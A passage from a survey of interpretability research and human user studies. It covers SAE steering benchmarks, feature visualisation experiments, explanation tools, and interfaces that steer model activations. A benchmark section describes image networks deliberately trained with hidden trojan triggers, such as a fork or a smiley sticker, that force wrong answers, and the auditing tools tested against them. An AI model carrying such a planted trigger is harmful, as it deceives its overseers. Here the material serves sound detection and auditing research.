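An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three marks makes the overall score zero. A model that produces gibberish about the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero, even though it mentions the bridge.

The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. These are average scores for some of the methods:

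| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best. The table also shows that a direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but nearly useless for steering the model, as the probe was. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better SAE features, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell to 0.157.

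They attribute the SAEs' poor scores partly to bad labels, which often described single words and missed broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by labelling features with the tags people had put on their Stack Exchange posts. With the best-matching features, SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though still worse than prompting. But the LoRA score came from a different set of concepts, and LoRA might also have done better on the new, simpler labels, as prompting did.

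Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial in which Danish undergraduates rated steered texts, as a check on the language model used as an automated judge. The students gave higher scores than the model on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the model was biased towards particular steering methods. The students were not given a task to do with an SAE.

### When interpretable and useful come apart

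If features that are easier to understand also steered better, a steering benchmark might roughly indicate how much people would understand. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE for interpretability and utility. To score interpretability, they had a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They used the steering score from AxBench to measure utility.

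They then compared every possible pair of SAEs, 4,005 in all, using Kendall's rank coefficient. Leaving aside ties, this is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. This means the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the scores were unrelated. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and indistinguishable from zero among the SAEs with the most features active at once.

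Many features barely affect a model's output, which could have obscured a stronger relationship between interpretability and steering performance. Wang and colleagues therefore selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about its next token. This improved steering by 52.5 per cent over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

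Neither score involved a human reader. "Interpretable" here means that a language model could predict when a feature would be active from a description of it. The results are good evidence that interpretable features don't necessarily make good controls, but they don't show whether either score predicts what an auditor would find. In the hiring audit, the auditor might think to test paired CVs after seeing the label "career break", even if steering the feature did nothing. A strong steering direction for a concept she already has in mind won't help her find a bias she hasn't thought of. Losing to prompting on AxBench is therefore a serious problem for SAEs as a way to control models, but much weaker evidence about their value in an investigation.

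### The case for curiosity

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, answered Nanda's post in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), adapted from a NeurIPS workshop talk. He compares the field to glassmaking in Murano, near Venice, around 1600. The glassmakers had turned an art into a practical business by making spectacles, and Bau does not object to that. In 1609 Galileo ground lenses of Murano glass for a telescope and raised its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian Senate ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for hours, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter, which was direct evidence that not everything revolves around the Earth.

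Bau thinks AI has created a similar moment. For thousands of years the human mind was the only example of rational thought that anyone could study. Now there is a second, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation. Questions about the nature of thinking, belief and meaning can become scientific, and he wants researchers to pursue them even without a practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great questions of his day rather than looking at random. Bau agreed and revised the post, so he is defending curiosity about important questions in particular.

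A commenter on the Google DeepMind post went further, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the uses of the most important breakthroughs. The commenter's example was Newton, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he invented it. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they still expect researchers to do too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. They suggest exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for a task that would confirm any insight.

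Orgad and colleagues reply that they do not disagree with Bau. They want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, but they do not require every project to be useful immediately. They add that an application helps show that a finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the method. Galileo's story is a fairly good example, because the senators could check the telescope against their own eyes, and confirm what it had shown once the ships came closer, before anyone had to rely on it for observations of Jupiter.

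The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how researchers should divide their time. Bau's argument defends research that aims to understand models for its own sake, which involves no claim about helping auditors that a user study could test. The argument doesn't exempt a paper from such a test if the paper justifies its tool as a way to help people oversee AI.

Bau divides his lab's goals into catching deceptive models, improving human insight and answering scientific questions. He considers human insight the most important and says the field does too little work on it. He proposes new training objectives and new ways for people to interact with models, but no experiment to test whether people's insight has grown. The work he recommends on this subject is a chess study, also cited by Orgad and colleagues, in which Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar concepts from the program AlphaZero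 and taught them to grandmasters.

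## Experiments on whether explanations and feature images help people

Since 2020, several groups have run simpler tests of human insight than teaching a program's concepts to chess grandmasters. They tested, mostly with crowdworkers and students, whether pictures or explanations of a model help people predict what it will do or find its faults. The experiments closest to mechanistic interpretability used pictures of what single parts of an image-recognition network respond to.

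### Pictures of what a unit responds to

A convolutional neural network (CNN), long the standard design for image recognition, contains thousands of units, each of which responds to some pattern anywhere in an image. *Feature visualisation* produces a synthetic picture of that pattern. A researcher starts with random noise x and changes the pixels step by step in the direction that most increases the unit's activation a(x):

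x ← x + η∇a(x)

where η sets the size of each step. On its own this procedure tends to produce noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make the results look more natural. Olah and colleagues relied on such pictures in their work on circuits.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared these synthetic pictures with a much simpler alternative, the real photographs that activate a unit most. Participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, a Google network, and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In the main experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. Their correct answers were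 almost four seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic pictures. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic pictures and 91 per cent for photographs.

Feature visualisations improved performance by about 30 percentage points over no reference images, but photographs improved it more. Without the comparison with photographs, a researcher would have reported the synthetic images as a success.

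The second experiment also found no significant difference between people who knew CNNs and people who didn't. Units that Olah and colleagues had picked out as especially interpretable were only slightly easier for participants than random ones, and that difference wasn't significant either. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is a fair answer for everyday use, but an auditor may also need to find a fault that no photograph in her collection would reveal. A bigger limitation is that the test images came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible.

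Defenders of synthetic pictures also argued that a synthetic picture should isolate the feature that matters, whereas a unit's top photographs might all show dogs' faces when the unit responds only to the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey-looking square over a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit strongly. Someone who knew that the unit responded to eyes should have picked the copy with the eyes showing.

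Fifty crowdworkers did the task in each of five conditions. They were right 60 per cent of the time without reference images and about 67 per cent of the time with any of the four kinds: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored about 63 per cent. The reference images helped, but people did little better than they could have by guessing from the photograph itself. The two lead authors, experts who had designed the test, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

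*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the newer networks it tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, another name for InceptionV1, which was then almost ten years old. Many researchers had hoped that larger and better-trained networks would be easier to understand. The study collected more than 130,000 responses to the earlier task of choosing between two photographs, using 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent on all of them. Even the largest of these networks is far smaller than a modern language model, so the experiment can't show what happens at today's scale.

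The same team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. The reference images stayed the same. Scores with photographs fell sharply, and scores with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. The participants had apparently learned what the most extreme images looked like, but not much about how the unit behaves in general.

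### Finding planted flaws

Predicting one unit's activation is very different from overseeing a model. The benchmark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) is closer to an audit game. It uses an image-recognition network trained to contain 12 *trojans*, each linking a hidden trigger to a particular wrong answer. A fork in a photograph makes the network more likely to answer "cicada", and a smiley sticker makes it answer "bullfrog".

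The researchers then used nine tools to generate pictures that might reveal each trigger. They showed each tool's pictures to a separate group of 100 people, who had to pick the right trigger from a list of eight. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools. Several tools did much better than the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing, but none led people to the right answer more than half the time. The group that saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool did well when the trigger was the overall style of an image, such as the texture of elephant skin.

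Two of the tools visualised the ten internal neurons that most strongly promoted the wrong answer. These pictures helped people less than pictures made to activate the output for that answer directly. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because networks usually detect a trigger through several neurons acting together, so pictures of single neurons add distractions.

The experiment compared participants' scores with the rate expected from guessing, but had no group that worked without a tool. Anyone with black-box access and the list of eight options could have tested each option directly, for example by giving the network photographs of forks and checking its output. The scores therefore measure how readable the pictures were, but don't establish whether the tools beat ordinary testing. A real audit would have no such list, which would make both methods harder. Casper and colleagues also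 warn that trojans may be easier to find than natural faults, because networks learn them unusually strongly.

They followed this with a public contest, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The entries set a new record on the benchmark, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The classifier might be relying on a spurious signal, meaning a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about such signals but not the other. A control group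 judged the model without explanations, while the other participants saw one of three kinds, including TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model is to a human-chosen concept represented as a direction in its activations. The researchers concluded that explanations may be ineffective for detecting a spurious signal that people don't already know about. TCAV can help only if someone thinks to test for the right concept.

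### Predicting a model's answers

Explainable AI researchers more often try to explain a single decision. *LIME*, one of their best-known methods, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which words or facts seemed to matter. LIME uses only inputs and outputs, not the model's internals, but researchers have made similar promises about how it would help people.

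Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested LIME and four other methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how a model would classify a film review, or whether it would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. The model was wrong in half the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer. In one version of the test, students first studied examples of the model's decisions and predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the other version, they predicted how the model would respond to an edited input.

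LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to 20. An explanation that compared each input with a typical example raised accuracy on edited inputs by about 10 points, with an interval from 1 to 18. The other 18 estimates were not statistically significant. If no method worked, about one of the 20 estimates would still be significant by chance, so the two positive results are weaker than they look. No group took the test twice without explanations, so practice could account for part of any gain. However, the intervals were wide enough that the study could have missed useful effects.

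Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's answer. Higher ratings did not reliably go with more correct predictions. For example, a combination of all the methods received the second-highest average rating on the income data but raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points.

One test item shows how an explanation can be correct but unhelpful. The model had classified the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for a condition that is enough to determine the model's answer, gave the word "bittersweet" as its explanation. The students then had to predict the model's answer after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no guidance about the edited one.

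### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An explanation is most valuable to an overseer when the model is wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* with 19 studies of 50 crowdworkers each. Many used photographs of birds with the species names hidden, so that participants couldn't rely on knowledge of birds. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. When the explanation was a GradCAM saliency map, they believed 72 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the incorrect ones.

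In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own saliency map, and chose the one they thought was correct. They were right 71 per cent of the time when the model had classified the bird correctly and 26 per cent of the time when it had not, about the rate expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute people's belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. This may be right, but they had no group that judged predictions without explanations, so some people may have been inclined to say yes regardless of the explanation. They left out such a group because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging.

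They also tested networks designed to be interpretable from the start. ProtoTree classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with small image patches from its training data, and shows the matches as its explanation. When participants rated how similar the matched patches looked, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's similarity scores. Such an explanation is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't see the resemblance.

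*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how HIVE evaluates part-prototype networks. It argues that people give unreliable answers when they have to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that hiding the activation values misrepresents how the networks decide. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because their pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoTree, for instance, can take ten steps to reach a decision, but participants judged only the last two. Some of the poor results may therefore be due to the simplification, although people overwhelmed by the full explanations wouldn't gain much from them either.

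Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6 points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Professionals and their everyday tasks

Crowdworkers judging birds have little reason to care about the answer, but two projects described in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) aimed to study real decisions. In the first, their group at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the company Feedzai and professional fraud analysts, who decided whether to approve online purchases. Every analyst saw the purchase details and a model's risk score. Adding explanations from LIME or two other popular methods did not improve their decisions.

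In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) revisited an earlier experiment with fraud analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). They changed the set-up to match the analysts' actual work more closely, and came to drastically different conclusions. So even a study with real professionals and real transactions can mislead if details of the task are unrealistic, which makes it risky to generalise from tests on bird photographs to the oversight of AI.

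The second project, *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), looked at tasks like finding a suitable reviewer for a scientific paper, using a simplified version in which ordinary participants matched a summary to one of several articles. Popular explanation methods highlighted passages in the articles. Participants who saw these highlights made significantly worse decisions than those who saw only the model's scores, though most of them believed the highlights helped. In one example, the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

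Chen and Talwalkar's group then built a tool specifically for this task. It highlighted the passages most similar to the summary, without explaining the model, and people who used it did better than those who had only the scores. In the invented hiring audit, a tool that picked out pairs of similar applications with very different scores might likewise help more than a list of active features.

Chen and Talwalkar tested a handful of methods on two tasks, which is too little to support their conclusion that "Existing XAI methods are not useful for decision-making". When Borowski and colleagues reviewed earlier human studies of explanations in 2020, they found slightly more studies with positive effects than with negative or inconclusive ones.

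### Findings since 2025

Recent experiments focus less on image networks and more on text written by language models. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) studied the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Reading this text requires only black-box access. The text may not reflect what the model computed, but it is one of the main alternatives to tools that examine a model's internals.

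The researchers had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, logic and factual questions and present its reasoning in six formats. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. For the error-finding task, each participant checked all six formats on one problem. The researchers had inserted an error into some versions, and participants had to say where the error was, or that there was none. At the end of the session, they chose the format they liked best.

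| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without step-by-step prompting | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

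The most popular format set out a plan first, but people located far more errors in plain step-by-step reasoning (95.5 per cent against 57.1). The preference was slight, at 13 people against 11. The false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent are also uncertain because each participant judged each format only once. They would correspond to two false alarms in 26 judgements and five in 24. The difference in locating errors is much harder to attribute to chance.

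People did check well with at least one popular format, though. They located 90.5 per cent of errors when the model split the problem into smaller ones, a format as popular as plain reasoning. That figure isn't strictly comparable with most of the others, because the researchers inserted errors into factual questions for only two of the formats. Participants also had some idea of what helped them. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, plain reasoning got the most votes.

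*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which 18 graduate students read the combined reasoning of four language models as a graph, a vote or a debate. They answered 82 per cent of comprehension questions correctly with the graph, 82 per cent with the vote and 79 per cent with the debate. The sample is too small for this null result to rule out a useful difference between the formats.

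In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), an online study of AI advice, many participants spent little time on the explanations and did not always consider them in detail. The researchers had not expected this, and their analysis was exploratory. The finding fits Buçinca and colleagues' suspicion about the ingredient lists in the meal experiment. A study of an interpretability tool should therefore record how long participants use it, since a null result could mean that they ignored it.

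### What carries over to newer tools

People who label an SAE feature usually look at the texts that activate it most, much as participants in the image experiments learned about a unit from its most extreme images. Those participants scored much lower when the test images were only slightly less extreme. Similarly, the label "career break" might fit a feature's top 20 texts well but fit an ordinary job application badly. A user study of such labels should therefore include texts on which the feature is only moderately active. It should also include a comparison like Borowski and colleagues' photographs, perhaps by giving one group the labels and another the top texts themselves.

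Some of these discouraging results may not apply to newer methods. The image experiments treated each unit as representing one feature, and researchers developed SAEs largely because single neurons often don't. Borowski and colleagues noticed that difficult units tended to have reference images with little in common. If much of the difficulty came from units that mix several features, methods that separate those features could do better. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes one of these newer methods, which breaks down a model's representation of an image into a few named concepts. In its user study, people rated these concepts as more relevant and informative than those from two older methods. But they only gave ratings, and they saw only images that the model had classified correctly, so the study did not test whether the concepts help people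 catch mistakes.

Participants in all these experiments looked at fixed material, often for only a few minutes, and could not change anything in the model. The crowdworkers therefore could not test a plausible saliency map the way an auditor can test a suspect feature label, by steering the feature and seeing whether the scores change.

Experience made little difference in the image experiments, although researchers often worry that a tool its makers find clear will baffle everyone else. Lay people did about as well as people who knew CNNs, and the two researchers who took their own test also gained little from the pictures. The pictures looked more informative than they were, and expertise could not make up for that. But the pictures were easy to read, and experience may matter more for an SAE viewer or a patching tool, which takes much more skill to use. If so, a maker's success with such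 a tool would be an even poorer guide to how well an auditor would do.

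## Studies of people using tools that show or change model internals

In a few other studies, people used a tool themselves, and in some they could change the model. Two of these randomly assigned people to use either the tool or an alternative. Participants designed a chatbot in one study and learned how language models produce text in the other.

### Designing a chatbot with its activations on display

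In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people recruited through Prolific each designed an emotional support chatbot by writing a *system prompt*, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. They then had ten minutes to chat with their chatbot, and could revise the prompt. The chatbots ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Before chatting, 42 participants saw a circular chart that predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out traits such as empathy, toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The other 38 saw definitions of the traits but no predictions.

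The predictions come from the model's activations. To find a direction for empathy, the researchers had the model answer 40 questions about everyday situations, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job. It answered each question under five instructions to be compassionate and five to be detached. Another language model rated the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended attitude. They then subtracted the average activation on the detached answers from the average on the compassionate ones, which gave a vector b. When a participant submits a prompt, the tool takes the activation a at the prompt's last token and calculates how far it extends in the direction of b:

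s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

This calculation is a *projection*. The top line multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom line is the length of b. If a were (3, 4) and b were (2, 0), the score would be (6 + 0) / 2 = 3. The 4 makes no difference because b's second entry is 0. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which have thousands of entries. A positive score predicts an empathetic chatbot and a negative score an unempathetic one. To put the traits on a common scale, the tool divides each positive score by the highest score the researchers got from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible, and treats negative scores in the same way.

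Participants liked the chart, giving it an average of 5.98 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again on seven-point scales. But it had no detectable effect on what they did. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 for people without it (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was about −0.4 to 0.5). The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages, were about equally satisfied, and ended up with chatbots that had similar trait scores. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts would produce an acceptable support chatbot. Participants in both groups also complained that ten minutes was too short.

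The main positive result was that people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more after the session, at 5.60 out of 7 against 5.13 for those who had not (p = 0.042). The interval around that difference ran from almost nothing to about 0.9 points. The group with the chart had also reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.437). This was the only significant result among the ten comparisons of questionnaire answers that the researchers list. The evidence that the chart raised trust is weak. Even a clear rise would be good only if the chatbots deserved the extra trust, which the study did not examine.

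Karny and colleagues also set out to learn whether the chart helps people predict a chatbot's behaviour. Participants predicted the traits on scales from 0 to 10, but only before the chart appeared. Afterwards they only rated how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and these ratings did not differ between the groups. So the study can't show whether anyone's predictions improved. Asking for the same predictions again would not have shown this either, because people with the chart had just seen the tool's answers. A fair test would have been to ask both groups to predict how the chatbot would respond in new conversations.

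The researchers also used the early predictions to claim that people are "miscalibrated" about the chatbots they design. For 11 of 15 traits, the average prediction differed significantly from the tool's score. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated. However, the researchers treated the tool's scores as the truth and did not compare the predictions or the scores with what the chatbots said.

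The scores may not be accurate enough for this purpose. The researchers validated them by having a language model write prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained at least 73 per cent of the variation in the scores for empathy and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. Part of the apparent miscalibration may be a mismatch between two scales, because a participant who rated empathy nine out of ten could not have known that the top of the tool's scale meant the most empathetic prompt the researchers had generated. People's predictions did correlate with the scores on all 15 traits. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, so they already had a fair idea of which prompts would make a chatbot more empathetic.

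One participant described the kind of benefit the researchers hoped for. This person had asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, noticed that both had little weight in the chart, and then caught the chatbot presenting false information. This is a single case, and it involves the traits that the tool tracks least well.

### Learning how a language model works

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with *Transformer Explainer*, an interactive web page that shows how text passes through the parts of GPT-2. PatchLens displays logit-lens readings in a grid, and users patch an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's. After exclusions, 61 non-experts remained, of whom 32 had used PatchLens and 29 had used Transformer Explainer. Both groups took the same 13-question multiple-choice test after using the tools.

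The PatchLens group answered 7.44 questions correctly on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The difference of −1.22 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.78 to 0.34, so Transformer Explainer could plausibly be ahead by more than two questions, while PatchLens is unlikely to be ahead by more than a third of one. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 questions or more, so it does not settle which tool taught more. The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways, and the Transformer Explainer group scored higher each time, although the gap shrank to 0.54 questions when they restored the six people they had excluded.

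The test covered general facts about how language models generate text. For example, participants needed to know that a model produces one token at a time, which text it can take into account, and that a confident answer may be wrong. Lincroft and colleagues restricted the questions to material that either tool could teach. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that participants could pass without investigating a model. The test did not cover finding out which activations affect an answer, which is the main thing that only PatchLens offers.

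The wording of one question may also have favoured Transformer Explainer users. All four options referred to the model's "weights", a term that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens tutorial. That question accounts for a quarter of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether PatchLens users hadn't learned the idea or just didn't recognise the word. They also gave no test beforehand and had no group without a tool, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

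Transformer Explainer was a demanding comparison condition. Lincroft and colleagues cite earlier research by its makers, in which its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read blog posts or watched videos. PatchLens might well have looked successful if the study had compared it with a blog post instead.

The clearest difference was in how many participants wrote at least one prompt from scratch, 21 of 32 with PatchLens and 1 of 29 with Transformer Explainer. One PatchLens user typed "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday", adapting a tutorial exercise about the model having access only to the prompt. The result is promising because auditors have to invent tests like this, but PatchLens encourages people to write their own prompts much more than Transformer Explainer does. PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its tutorial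 suggests trying one's own at every step, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already running. Participants often kept the form of a tutorial question and changed its content. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kinds of question to ask. They did not assess whether participants drew the right conclusions from the answers.

PatchLens users answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and Transformer Explainer users 67 per cent, but PatchLens users rated their own understanding higher, at 3.45 out of 5 compared with 3.30. Although both differences are uncertain, there is no sign that PatchLens users knew they had scored lower. They also found their session less mentally demanding, with a median rating of 7 out of 10 compared with 8. PatchLens users complained more about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users complained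 more about jargon.

Even a clear gain in knowledge might not make people better at checking a model. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. But Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students more accurate at judging a model's responses.

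### Finding and fixing faults by steering

The participants in both randomised studies were members of the public with no particular fault to look for. Two studies without randomised groups come closer to an overseer's work.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a display of what a chatbot appears to infer about its user. They trained probes on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat shows the current predictions. Users can also set a prediction themselves, for instance gender to "male", and the tool then steers the model to match and generates a new answer. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used a plain chatbot, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. They asked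 for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers. One participant had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three users got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Chen and colleagues had not expected some of these biases, so a tool's users can evidently find things its makers missed.

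The study did not measure how many biases people would have found without the panel. With an ordinary chatbot, a user can say "I'm a man", ask again as a woman, and compare the answers. Five participants said they preferred the buttons to writing such prompts, and that convenience could help if people otherwise wouldn't make the comparison. But a difference between two answers may be due to chance, and a model steered towards "low status" may not respond as it would to someone who is actually poor. The researchers did check that the steering worked roughly as intended. For each of the four attributes, they generated answers to 30 questions under opposite settings, and GPT-4 could tell which was which at least 93 per cent of the time.

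The panel's predictions about users were only moderately accurate. After six turns of conversation, it was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Over whole conversations, it was more accurate for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent). For an overseer, though, it matters more that the panel shows what the model is acting on than that it is right about the user. It did this correctly when it misclassified one man as a woman and the chatbot, acting on the same mistake, suggested dresses.

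Participants trusted the chatbot more when the panel described them correctly, but several lost trust when they saw the chatbot give stereotyped answers. This is more useful than knowing that trust rose on average, because people who discover that a chatbot is biased should trust it less. Participants were also significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the panel than without it, though five described its guesses about them as uncomfortable.

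Labarta and colleagues gave their eight machine-learning researchers and engineers two specific faults to diagnose. The model was CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. In one task, writing in a picture overrode what the picture showed, so that the model took a banana for a zebra. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job from doctor to nurse or from chief executive to secretary. Participants first saw a list of SAE features, ranked by how much each seemed to contribute to the prediction. They then got a slider for each feature, which changes its activation a to

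a′ = a(1 + m)

where m runs from −1, which switches the feature off, to 1, which doubles it.

All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Most did it by switching off a feature they suspected. One participant corrected the banana-type error on the fourth attempt without recognising the fault or the feature responsible. A successful repair is therefore not proof of understanding, though this doesn't matter if the aim is only to repair a prediction. Only one of the eight understood what the slider did to the activations.

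Steering seemed to change how the participants reasoned. With only the ranked list, they looked for features that seemed related to the error. Once they had sliders, all eight completed at least one test of whether a feature was causing it, and six said they now based their trust on how the model had responded. The researchers note that practice may explain some of the change, because participants always used the sliders second. Three participants worried that changing one feature would disturb others, and three pointed out that fixing the error on one picture does not show that it is fixed on the rest.

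The tasks were also too easy to show what the tool adds. The interface displayed the correct label, and both faults involved something visible in the picture. One participant wanted a case where they "genuinely could not figure it out on their own". Because everyone succeeded, no other tool could have done better, and a group with no tool might have diagnosed the faults just as well by covering up the writing in the picture.

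### Searching for features and noticing their effects

*ConceptViz* (2025) describes a visual tool for finding SAE features by concept. A user types in a concept such as "plant", browses a map of features with related labels, and then tests a feature on new text or steers it. In one of the paper's worked examples, the user noticed that a feature with a label about plants was also active on "plant" meaning a factory, because the tool highlights texts on which a feature is strongly active but its label fits badly.

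The user study in *ConceptViz* involved twelve computer science students who all knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They then rated the tool, and the average for each question was between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. *ConceptViz* does not report whether the students found a suitable feature or how long they took. The researchers could easily have measured performance on the search task and compared it with that of a group searching a plain list of labels. They could also have counted how many students spotted a misleading label.

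Interfaces for the general public may have quite different uses. *Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* tested a simplified steering tool with lay users and concluded that its most valuable use for them was creating personas for particular purposes, which is closer to customising a model than to checking it.

Anyone who steers a model also has to judge from its output whether the steering worked. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested how readers perceive steered text. They calculated a direction for each of six emotions from the model's activations on labelled Reddit comments, and added it at every layer at one of eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each of 190 people read 48 texts in random order, one for every combination of emotion and strength, and rated the intensity of each emotion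 from 0 to 7.

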